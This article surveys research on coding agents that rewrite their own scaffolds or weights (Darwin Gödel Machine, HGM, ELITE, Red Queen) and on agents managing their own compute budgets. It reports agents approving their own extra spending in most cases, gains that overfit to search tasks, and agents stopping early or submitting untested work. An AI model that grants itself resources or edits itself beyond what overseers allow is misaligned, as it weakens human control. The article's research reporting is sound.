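One successful round of self-improvement doesn't establish that more will follow. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) constructs two cases with the same language model, starting agent, tests and successful first change. Further improvement is possible in one case, but in the other no later change makes any difference to users. Measurements from the first round can't distinguish the two cases without further assumptions about how updates work. Wang and colleagues observed a related mismatch in real coding agents: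 some with high scores produced poor descendants, while some with lower scores produced descendants that improved further. To find out whether an agent can keep improving, researchers have to let it run for several rounds and test the results on tasks it has not seen.

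## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

Since 2025, several research groups have let coding agents edit their own scaffolds for days at a time and then measured the result. Coding agents suit these experiments because they are built to change programs, and their scaffold is itself a program. An agent that gets better at changing programs should therefore also get better at editing itself. Most of these experiments rely on this assumption, and some of the later ones tested it.

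An agent that scores higher after rewriting its code may have improved in general, improved only on the tasks that guided the search, or just used more compute per task. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing the updated agent with a frozen copy of the old one, under matched conditions and on held-out tasks. It also matters whether the gain carries over to other benchmarks and models, whether the improved agent makes better improvements, and how much a newer model would have added anyway.

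### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adopts Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but tests the rewrites on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof that they help. The system, DGM, keeps an archive of agents descended from one deliberately crude agent. That first agent ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and its only tools were a command line and an editor that could only show or overwrite a whole file.

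DGM made 80 new agents, one per round, as follows.

1. It picks a parent from the archive. The chance of being picked rises with an agent's score and falls with the number of working children it already has.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and writes a feature request for the parent's scaffold. The parent then implements the request in its own code.
3. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents get another 140.
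4. The child enters the archive if it can still edit a codebase, even if it scored below its parent. About half the children (51.3%) passed this check.

The weight in the first step is 1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))), divided by one plus the number of working children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With four working children, its weight falls to 0.1. A childless agent that solves only 20% gets about 0.05. DGM therefore favours strong agents but still sometimes selects weak ones. People wrote these rules, and the agents could not change them.

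The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, each with hidden tests for the fix. Zhang and colleagues used 200 of these issues, and their agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. OpenHands, the best openly available agent built by people, scored 51.0% on the same tasks with the same model.

A second experiment used Polyglot, a collection of programming exercises in six languages, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, which also included tasks that had played no part in choosing the winning agent.

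The edits were ordinary engineering. DGM enabled its editor to show selected lines and replace single strings. It also made the agent attempt a task several times, take earlier attempts into account, and have a model pick the best solution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run, so some of the 30-point gain may come from extra compute.

### What self-editing and the archive contributed

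Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of DGM with one part changed.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The parent is always the best scorer so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the parent is always the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row comes closest to testing self-improvement, because there the editor never benefits from its own edits. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified still nearly doubled. A fixed editor therefore produced 19 of the 30 points gained, and self-editing accounts for at most the other 11.

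Even those 11 points are uncertain. The full run cost more than twice as much as the run with a fixed editor, and an 11-point gap between two scores from 200 separate tasks would be only about 2.2 standard errors. The Polyglot result is firmer because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, compared with 28.0% for the fixed editor.

Without the archive, DGM barely improved, because one bad edit damaged the agent that had to make the next edit. The archive also kept versions that scored below their parents, and two of these were ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent. A search that discarded every such version would have lost that lineage.

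### Choosing parents by their descendants

Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison published the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) in 2025. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA uses only the agent with the best benchmark result as the editor. One helper then studies the archive and proposes an improvement, another implements it, and a separate step verifies the result.

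Both SICA and DGM use a high score as a sign that an agent will have good descendants. Wang and colleagues tested this on finished searches by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the correlation was 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for DGM, where 1 would mean perfect prediction.

Their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks and its children pass 15 of 60, while agent B passes 8 of 20 and its children pass 36 of 60. A scores higher than B on its own, but A and its children together pass 34% of their tasks, compared with 55% for B and its children, so HGM would usually develop B. The pooled rate had a correlation of 0.78 with later success when agents with more tests were given more weight, and 0.51 without the weighting. The unweighted figure is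 only slightly higher than SICA's 0.44 and DGM's 0.41.

Wang and colleagues then started all three methods from the same agent, which solved 24 of the 60 tasks. GPT-5 wrote the edits and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. HGM's final agent solved 34, DGM's 32 and SICA's 30, although SICA's run broke down less than halfway through because its inputs kept exceeding the model's length limit. A difference of two tasks is too small to rank the methods. HGM's advantage in efficiency is clearer: it used 517 processor-hours, compared with 1,231 for DGM.

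### Letting the evaluator change

All three methods use a fixed test to measure progress, and the test stops being useful once agents solve nearly all of it. Some work, such as writing a research paper, has no such test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluator evolve alongside the agents. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

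For coding, the system evolves agents that write patches and agents that review them, in a shared codebase. It divides the search into epochs. Within an epoch, one reviewer stays fixed, and its verdicts count towards a coder's score along with the benchmark's own tests. At the end of the epoch, a challenger can replace the reviewer only if it does better on a fixed set of patches already labelled as accepted or rejected. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, since scores from different reviewers aren't comparable.

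The main experiment used GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks. The Red Queen search produced an agent that passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an HGM-style search with a fixed evaluator. The two searches were about level at equal token use, but the fixed-evaluator search then found no better agent, while the Red Queen search kept improving. On Polyglot, with GPT-5.5, the difference was small, at 71.7% against 69.9%.

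The evidence is weaker for work without a benchmark. Four automated reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of the papers by the best Red Queen writer, compared with 21.8% of those by the fixed-evaluator version. But one of the four accepted 5% of the Red Queen writer's papers and another accepted 86%, and no human reviewer read any of them. In mathematical proof writing, the best evolved agent averaged 4.03 points out of 7, excluding the system's own grader, while a human-designed pipeline averaged 4.08.

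Evolving the evaluator helped correct a bias toward AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted them 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The search then found a reviewer that was about equally strict with AI and human papers, but somewhat less accurate overall.

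### Editing without benchmark scores

Running every candidate on a benchmark is slow and expensive, and two approaches avoid it. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes one of them, an agent that starts with only a command line and edits its own scaffold while it works on a task. There are no candidates to test because the agent does no search beforehand. It reportedly outperformed the leading hand-designed agents on SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. But a tool it builds for one task is a lasting improvement only if the agent starts later tasks with that tool.

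*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that develops agents over successive generations without scoring them. ELITE proposes seven focused changes and implements each one in a separate copy of the same parent. The model then reads the resulting programs, decides which changes are compatible, and rewrites those as one new agent. In one case, it combined a change that let the agent read a command's full output with another that reported whether the command had failed. Automatic checks confirm that the new agent runs and can call its tools, but they don't measure how well it solves tasks.

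With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ELITE raised the score on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6% without any task runs during the search. DGM reached 86.7% and HGM 88.3% from the same start, but each used about 800 task runs. Without the basic checks, ELITE's final agent averaged 59.4%, no better than the starting agent.

So most of the gain was available without measuring anything. But people still had to run a benchmark afterwards to establish that ELITE had worked, so the finding doesn't mean that evaluators are unnecessary.

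### Do the gains carry over?

DGM's improvements transferred unevenly to other benchmarks and models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for its ancestor. With o3-mini in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same scaffold raised the SWE-bench score from 23.0% to 33.0%. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well, raising the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%, and with two Claude models its advantage on Polyglot was just over one point.

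The ELITE experiments provide a stricter comparison. Each of the three methods started from the same scaffold, ran three times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and was then tested on two benchmarks not used in the search.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro subset (guided DGM and HGM) | SWE-bench Verified subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
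| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

DGM and HGM gained more than 26 points on the tasks they searched on and almost nothing on other tasks. About a third of ELITE's gain carried over to SWE-bench Verified and a fifth to Polyglot. Five of HGM's eight authors also worked on ELITE, so they are unlikely to have deliberately set up HGM to do badly. The contrast was smaller with Qwen-3.7-Plus, where HGM gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 8 on Polyglot, though this result comes from a single run.

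One variant of ELITE tested the seven children on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks in each round and kept the best one instead of merging their changes. Its SWE-bench Pro score rose to 91.7%, the highest of any variant, but it scored below standard ELITE on both other benchmarks. Choosing by score seems to favour changes that suit the tasks used to choose, although this variant ran only once.

Gains can carry over to a different model or to new tasks. When run with Qwen-3.7-Plus, a scaffold that ELITE had evolved with DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat the transferred DGM and HGM scaffolds on all three benchmarks. Wang and colleagues tested HGM's best agent on 207 unseen tasks from SWE-bench Lite. With GPT-5 mini, it solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor and 39.6% for the leading hand-designed agent.

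Agents do much worse when they have to improve a program for cases they can't see. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five coding agents, including ones running GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, on improving five working agents. Only 13 of the 25 attempts beat the starting version on held-out cases. On average, no coding agent closed more than 5% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score, which would be a gain of 2 points from a start of 60%. Each coding agent had a single session rather than a long search. They were editing other agents rather than themselves, but self-improvement also depends on being able to improve an agent for unseen work.

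### Does a better agent make better improvements?

If self-improvement compounds, an agent's later edits should be better than its early ones. The only direct evidence of this from the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is its advantage over a run with a fixed editor. In the full system, 51.3% of child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the fixed-editor run. The figure was also 32.5% in a run where agents edited themselves but the system kept no archive of earlier agents. Self-editing therefore produced more reliable editors only when the search could also choose among many parents.

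In one ELITE run that Ren, Rong and colleagues followed generation by generation, the first accepted update produced most of the gain, raising the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more updates added another 5 points, with two dips along the way. Six of the seven separate first edits had already reached between 76.7% and 83.3% on their own, while the seventh broke the agent almost completely. Since six different edits each helped so much, the starting scaffold probably had serious faults that many sensible changes would fix.

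ELITE also worked on mini-swe-agent, an established and widely used minimal agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. This agent improved more gradually. Its SWE-bench Pro score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first accepted update, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. The final agent also gained 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot. These results show that improvement can continue after the obvious repairs. Neither run shows improvement speeding up, but both had little room left near the top of the scale.

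AIDE², from the company Weco AI, comes closer to testing the ability to make improvements, because it edits an agent that does AI research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues let it run for eight days without human help. It benchmarked altered versions of itself on AI research tasks, kept those that did best on hidden evaluations, and let each accepted version make the next round of edits. It found seven successive improvements, including a new search policy and ways to compress its growing working memory. The gains carried over to tasks and fields outside the search. In all four comparisons, the best version matched or beat a strong production agent designed by people.

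Those seven steps show that an agent can inherit its own changes and keep finding more, but not that it became better at finding them. A fixed editor might also have found seven improvements in eight days. A cleaner test would give the first and last versions of the agent the same unfamiliar program to improve, with equal compute, and compare the results.

### How much a newer model would have given

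DGM, HGM, the Red Queen system and ELITE all left the model's weights unchanged. A higher score therefore means the scaffold lets the model use more of the ability it already had, or makes it work longer. Such gains are useful because tests in a crude scaffold can badly understate what a model can do, but they don't show that the model has learned to reason better. The same frozen model also writes the next edit or judges which edits to keep, so better tools can help with those tasks, but the model's underlying skill stays the same.

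Changing the model often affects an agent's score as much as evolving its scaffold does. In the ELITE experiments, the starting agent solved 33.3% of the SWE-bench Pro subset with Qwen-3.7-Plus and 60.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This 26.7-point difference is about as large as the best gain from any of the searches. The best evolved Qwen agent solved 50.0%, still less than the starting agent with DeepSeek. HGM's results on unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks are similar. Evolution added 5.3 points, and replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 in the evolved scaffold added another 8.7.

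More reasoning by the same model can also make up much of the difference. Iacob and colleagues evolved their agents at low reasoning effort, then also tested them at higher settings.

| Reasoning effort (GPT-6 Astra, DeepSWE) | Plain model in mini-swe-agent | Evolved, fixed evaluator | Evolved, Red Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

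The Red Queen scaffold's advantage over the plain model falls from 13.3 points at low effort to 2.7 at high effort, and the fixed-evaluator agent loses its advantage entirely. Much of the evolved scaffolds' benefit at low effort seems to substitute for longer thinking. The scaffolds could still be worthwhile if they use fewer tokens than longer thinking does.

A better model doesn't always make improving the scaffold unnecessary, however. In DGM's original scaffold, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, no more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the evolved scaffold it solved 59.5%, so it needed better tools to solve most of those tasks. A good scaffold can also make up for a weaker model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with ELITE's scaffold scored slightly higher on SWE-bench Pro than Claude Opus 5.5 did with the improved mini-swe-agent.

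### Editing the weights

Some recent systems change the model as well as the scaffold. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) alternated between revising the scaffold and training the weights of a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The model first studies its failures and proposes six scaffold revisions, and the system keeps the best one. Reinforcement learning, which makes successful behaviour more likely, then adjusts the weights with the new scaffold in place. Tasks that the model never solved during training become the test set for the next round of scaffold edits.

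After two rounds of changing both the scaffold and the weights, the average score on three coding benchmarks rose from 57.8% to 64.8%. Changing only the scaffold raised it to 60.1%, and changing only the weights raised it to 61.9%. All the training tasks came from Python projects, but the score on nine other programming languages also rose by 5.5 points. Changing only the scaffold raised that score by 0.1 points.

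Wei and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, propose the scaffold edits. With the small model's weights unchanged, Opus's edits brought the average to 63.5%, most of the way to the complete self-improvement loop's score. Combining Opus's edits with weight training gave 66.3%. The small model gained more from Opus's scaffold edits than from its own.

In this system, a standard training algorithm still calculates the new weights. Two papers from November 2026 describe experiments without that algorithm. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion weights receives those weights, its graded answers and the ability to run itself. It diagnoses its errors, changes the weights directly, tests the edit on practice problems and submits the edit only if it helps.

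One such edit made the model 6.6 points more accurate on unseen problems, and its accuracy rose throughout eight consecutive sessions. In one family of models, only the largest improved, while the smaller ones either made no edit or made themselves worse. The improvement also requires no extra compute per answer, unlike a scaffold that makes repeated attempts.

*Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a similar system, SELFWRITE, in which the model writes a program that constructs the weight edit. Limits on the size and complexity of each edit keep the model from changing too much at once. If the edited model solves more held-out problems, the system merges the edit permanently, and the edited model writes the next edit. Earlier methods usually did not carry changes forward in this way. SEAL, for example, discarded the adapted weights after each episode, and MetaRSI went back to the original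 model for every round of training.

These experiments meet the inheritance condition more fully than scaffold editing does, because the model being changed also produces the next change. But eight rises in a row don't establish that the model is getting better at editing itself, since an editor of constant skill could also produce them by fixing one fault after another. Researchers could test this with a comparison run in which the original model writes every edit, as Zhang and colleagues did with DGM's fixed editor.

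## Experiments on whether agents can manage their own budgets

In most of the self-improvement experiments, people decided how much compute the agents could use. An agent that manages its own budget has to track what it has used, predict what a task will still need, stop work that is unlikely to succeed, and move resources to better uses. Suppose an agent has a million tokens to fix five bugs and has already used 400,000 on one of them. It has to keep count of those tokens, estimate whether another 100,000 would fix that bug, and compare this with what the same 100,000 could achieve on the other four.

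Most experiments test how an agent handles the budget for a single task. Far fewer test whether it can move resources between tasks, although self-allocation depends most on that ability.

### Keeping track of what has been spent

A scaffold can count tokens exactly, so an agent doesn't need to keep its own tally. Researchers have instead tested whether agents behave differently when they can see the count.

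Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* reports experiments in which agents did not manage their own budgets. GPT-5.4 worked on SWE-bench Verified issues with a starting budget of 50,000 tokens each, and a live counter in its prompt showed how much was left. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget. Spending, number of steps and success rates barely changed, even when the agent's score fell with every token it used. The agent could also call a tool to ask for more budget, but never did in over 5,000 turns. Ramp sells spend-management software, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that companies need outside controls on what agents spend. Ramp also mentions robustness checks but doesn't publish their figures.

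A team mostly from Google had more success with web-search agents. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, added a "Budget Tracker" that showed the agent after every tool response how many searches and page visits it had used and had left. Unlike Ramp's counter, the tracker came with advice on how to search when the budget was high or low. It raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three 2025 models and three benchmarks.

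The tracker also saved money. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent web browsing, Gemini 2.5 Pro without the tracker answered 12.6% correctly with a limit of 100 calls per tool, at 9.9 cents per question. With the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool, it answered 12.8% correctly at 6.8 cents. The agent without the tracker made only about 14 of the 100 searches allowed, on average, because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck.

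Liu and colleagues then built BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling), which adds planning and self-checking. The agent keeps a tree of subtasks, including the failed ones, so it doesn't repeat searches. When it proposes an answer, it checks it against each condition in the question and decides whether to accept it, continue with the same approach or try another with the remaining budget.

BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's BrowseComp accuracy from 12.6% to 24.6%, but much of the gain came from using more of the budget, because BATS keeps starting new attempts until the budget runs out. Accuracy was 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, and 14.6% without planning and checking. On a sample of 200 questions, BATS also beat a majority vote over repeated ordinary attempts at similar cost, so it also uses a given budget better.

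A limit on searches may be easier to respect than a limit on tokens, because an agent chooses each search but uses tokens with every word it writes. The training method in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) makes token use an explicit choice too. Before each step, the agent states how many tokens it will use, and afterwards it is told how many it used.

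### Predicting what a task still needs

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can estimate their remaining costs partway through a task. They first let an agent attempt the task and recorded the cost of every step. Then they replayed the record up to each step and asked the same model either to give a range for the remaining cost or to say that the task was impossible. Because they asked after the run, the model's answers didn't add to the cost it was predicting.

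A range scored points only if it contained the number of tokens the task still needed, and narrower ranges scored more. If a task needed 1,000 more tokens, a range of 900 to 1,200 scored 0.7, while a range of 500 to 1,500 scored nothing because its width equaled the 1,000 tokens needed.

The experiments covered five models and four kinds of task: Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), questions that needed several searches, SWE-bench issues, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. Weaker models' estimates were more optimistic than those of stronger models.

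How well a model did a task was only weakly correlated with how well it predicted the task's cost (about 0.35). Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most SWE-bench issues, at 71.9%, but only 30.3% of its predicted ranges contained the true cost, compared with 44.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant, which solved 57.8% of the issues. In the warehouse, the models usually predicted storage use better than a simple formula that assumed the average so far would continue, but they often did no better than the formula at predicting money.

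Training helped, but unevenly. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, to estimate costs on Sokoban. Its accuracy in judging whether a puzzle could still be solved within the budget rose from 25.5% to about 90%, but the share of its estimated cost ranges that contained the true cost rose only from 10.5% to 47%. The same kind of training brought that share to 78.5% on the warehouse task and left it at zero on SWE-bench. Models trained on one kind of task kept 17% to 36% of their score on another. This is a serious limitation for research, where the tasks keep changing.

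### Stopping work that will probably fail

The same experiments show that agents recognise failure late. In failed runs, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their estimates dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, their warnings were useful. Stopping each run at the first warning of "impossible" would have saved 28% of the tokens in failed runs with Claude Opus 4.7 and 64% with GPT-5.2 Instant. Across the five models, the success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. The savings don't include the tokens used to produce the estimates.

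This trade is worthwhile only if the savings exceed the value of the lost successes. Suppose an agent runs 100 tasks at $1 each and 40 of them fail. Halving the cost of the failures saves $20. If the rule also loses three successes, it pays off only when a success is worth less than about $7.

Ramp forced its coding agent to decide whether to continue when it reached the token limit. The agent approved its own extra spending 97% of the time when approval was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented both options neutrally. The prompt's wording changed many decisions even though the state of the work was the same.

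Ramp then had a separate controller model make the decision based on the task, the files changed, the tests run and the tokens used. In half of the 100 test cases, the agent would have succeeded with more budget. The controller earned one point for approving a run that succeeded, half a point for refusing, and nothing for approving a run that failed, so it should have approved only when success was more likely than failure. Claude Opus 4.7 decided correctly in 67% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 65%. The other four models scored between 49% and 56%, which can't be distinguished from guessing in a sample this small.

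All six models made the right decision every time when Ramp told them each task's probability of success. They could apply the rule, but they couldn't estimate the probability from the state of the work. They were also easily swayed. When a supposed colleague gave misleading advice, GPT-5.4 Mini was right in only 6% of cases. Four of the controllers approved between 53% and 59% of requests according to Ramp's table, although Ramp's text says they approved nearly all of them. Based on the table, their mistakes look more like guesswork than a strong bias towards spending.

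Agents can also stop too early. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into programs that need little compute to handle large workloads, and 39 of the 60 runs ended because the agent declared the task complete. One agent opened a file with millions of items, overlooked a warning that the tool had cut the file short, and submitted 49 answers with about 4.95 million tokens left. A better sense of its budget would not have prevented that mistake.

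Some researchers train models to stop reasoning when further improvement no longer justifies the compute. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper, based the training reward on the value of computation, so extra reasoning raised the reward only if it improved the answer by enough to outweigh a penalty for the computation used. The trained models used 20% to 37% fewer tokens with about the same accuracy.

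*Anytime Verified Agents* (Patel, 2026) left the decision to a controller instead. The controller estimates how uncertain the current answer is and how much more reliable another step would make it. It divides a budget set by the user among exploring new lines of reasoning, sampling more answers and checking them, and stops early when it can. With GPT-5 and GPT-4o on mathematics, question-answering and short programming tasks, it reached the same reliability as fixed strategies at lower cost. The tasks were short and had definite answers, unlike a research project.

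### Tasks that need a larger budget

Whether a task is hopeless depends on the budget. In the *BAGEN* experiments, a Sokoban run that exceeded 2,500 tokens counted as a failure, even if a few more moves would have solved the puzzle.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports tests with far larger budgets. For about 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks, frontier models succeeded only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On two software benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

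A low cap can also hide how quickly models are improving. AISI estimated each model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models on the cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the upward trend in time horizons among frontier models from the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

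More compute doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks this is because extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A good stopping rule therefore has to depend on the kind of task. It may also need updating with each new model, since a rule tuned on an older model could make a newer one stop too soon.

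### Dividing one budget among several tasks

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R³-Bench*, tested directly whether models can move resources between tasks. They gave six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. The problems in each set shared one budget, equal to 20% or 80% of what the model used without a limit. In some runs the model could only reason in writing, while in others it could also run commands and code.

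Wang and colleagues also gave the model each problem separately, at several budget levels. From the success rates, they calculated how the model could have divided the shared budget to solve the most problems. This calculated division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and matched it in the other. The gap was largest for Tencent's Hy-3 when it used tools on abstract reasoning problems with the larger budget. It solved an average of 0.80 problems out of six, while the best division would have given 4.32.

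No agent could fully close this gap, because the calculation uses success rates that an agent can't know at the start. An equal split of the budget is a fairer comparison. With the larger budget and no tools, the equal split beat three of the six models' own divisions according to the paper's abstract, and four according to its results section. This comparison still somewhat favours the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any recorded attempt succeeded within that problem's share of the budget.

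Without tools, the models used too much of their budget on the first problem. With the tight budget, it took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the output, compared with an equal share of 16.7%, even though the problems were in random order. Every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first at both budgets. More capable models were no better at dividing the budget within the range tested.

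With tools, the models could check their progress on a problem and change strategy, but they often didn't. Four of the six changed their strategy in response to new evidence in 38.5% to 63.4% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never did. In programming, it helped to require the agent to try every problem once before using more of its budget on any of them. With the tight budget, this rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average from 2.60 to 4.10 solved problems, and the other two models tested also improved. In mathematics and abstract reasoning, the rule sometimes made results worse. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since compiling and testing a program shows whether more work is likely to help.

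In *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a programming contest in which every token, test and second came out of one fixed budget. Frontier agents failed to balance accuracy against resource use, whether they worked alone or in groups.

### Choosing the next experiment

Choosing the next experiment also allocates compute, because each experiment uses compute that another could have used. Anthropic tested how well Claude models make this choice, using real research sessions from January to March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher took an unproductive detour, showed the models only the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest the next step. Another Claude, which was shown how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. It rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of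 cases, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.5.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers went wrong, so the 64% doesn't show that the model has better judgement than they do. Suppose a person and a model are equally good, and the quality of each one's suggestions varies at random. The model will win 75% of the time if they are compared only when the person's suggestion was in the worse half of its usual range, and 25% of the time if it was in the better half.

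Anthropic found the same pattern in a second set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, where the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a model won 64% of the time when researchers chose badly and 20% when they chose well, it would win more than half of all comparisons only if researchers chose badly in more than two-thirds of their decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of progress, because both models were tested on the same moments. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to compare the known results of the researcher's choice with its own prediction of where the model's suggestion would have led.

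In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a model designed experiments for one of eight AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent ran them using up to 40 hours of chip time on a single Nvidia H100. The model could cancel an experiment that looked unpromising. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same limits, and the best attempt became the baseline.

This baseline needed an estimated 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Frontier models' compute advantage over the baseline has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores, regardless of the compute used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The tasks have clear scores and quick feedback, which makes it easier to choose well.

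Choosing among experiments with less clear-cut results seems harder. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, the models proposed sets of five small experiments and ranked them, and other agents then attempted all 415 proposals. AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The experiment a model ranked first matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but there was no evidence that it was better than the one the model had written down first.

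A separate predictor may do better. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict which of an agent's many candidate solutions was worth running. This raised the agent's average score on a machine-learning benchmark from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the predictor could run small pilot experiments first. The guided agent took about 15 hours to reach the level that the unguided agent reached in 24.

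### Managing a research budget

Few experiments have an AI system divide compute among several research projects. In the closest tests, it manages the whole budget for one project. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave agents $500 to improve a small open model and its scaffold on one benchmark. The agents decided how much to spend on generating data, training and testing, and could check their balance at any time. Each agent did this for five benchmarks, with $2,500 in total, but could not move money between them.

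| Agent | Average share of the gap to a perfect score closed | Spent, of $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | $1,910 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.3% | $2,084 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.4% | $1,096 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.9% | $1,343 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.2% | $862 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 20.8% | $162 |

The agent that spent least came last, but spending doesn't explain the rest of the ranking. DeepSeek's agent beat GPT-6 Astra while spending less, though it took about twice as long. The GPT agents chose to stop early, and GPT-6 Sol submitted two systems without completing a test of either. Spending more on training often didn't help either, since the more heavily trained version scored lower in eight of ten small comparisons.

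Meng and colleagues also doubled the budget for two agents on two benchmarks. Three of the four results improved, two of them by less than 3 points. In the fourth, Claude Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440 and scored 6 points lower. They ran each setting only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. No agent used its whole budget, even with the extra $500.

In other systems, people still set the main spending rules. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes a model that proposes experiments to run on a cluster of chips and is given the remaining budget. Fixed thresholds determine when it moves from broad exploration to refining its best results, and it stops when the budget reaches zero. All the reported campaigns ended because the budget ran out, so they don't show whether the model would have stopped at a good point on its own.

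## What self-improvement costs and when it pays

Improving an agent uses compute before it saves any. If a change costs 10 million tokens to find and saves 20,000 tokens on every later task, it pays for itself after 500 tasks:

break-even number of tasks = cost of finding the change ÷ saving per task

Tests and failed candidates also use tokens, so if only one of four such changes works, the break-even point rises to 2,000 tasks. The change also has to stay useful for that long. If a new model makes a 10-million-token change obsolete after 300 tasks, the change has used 4 million more tokens than it saved.

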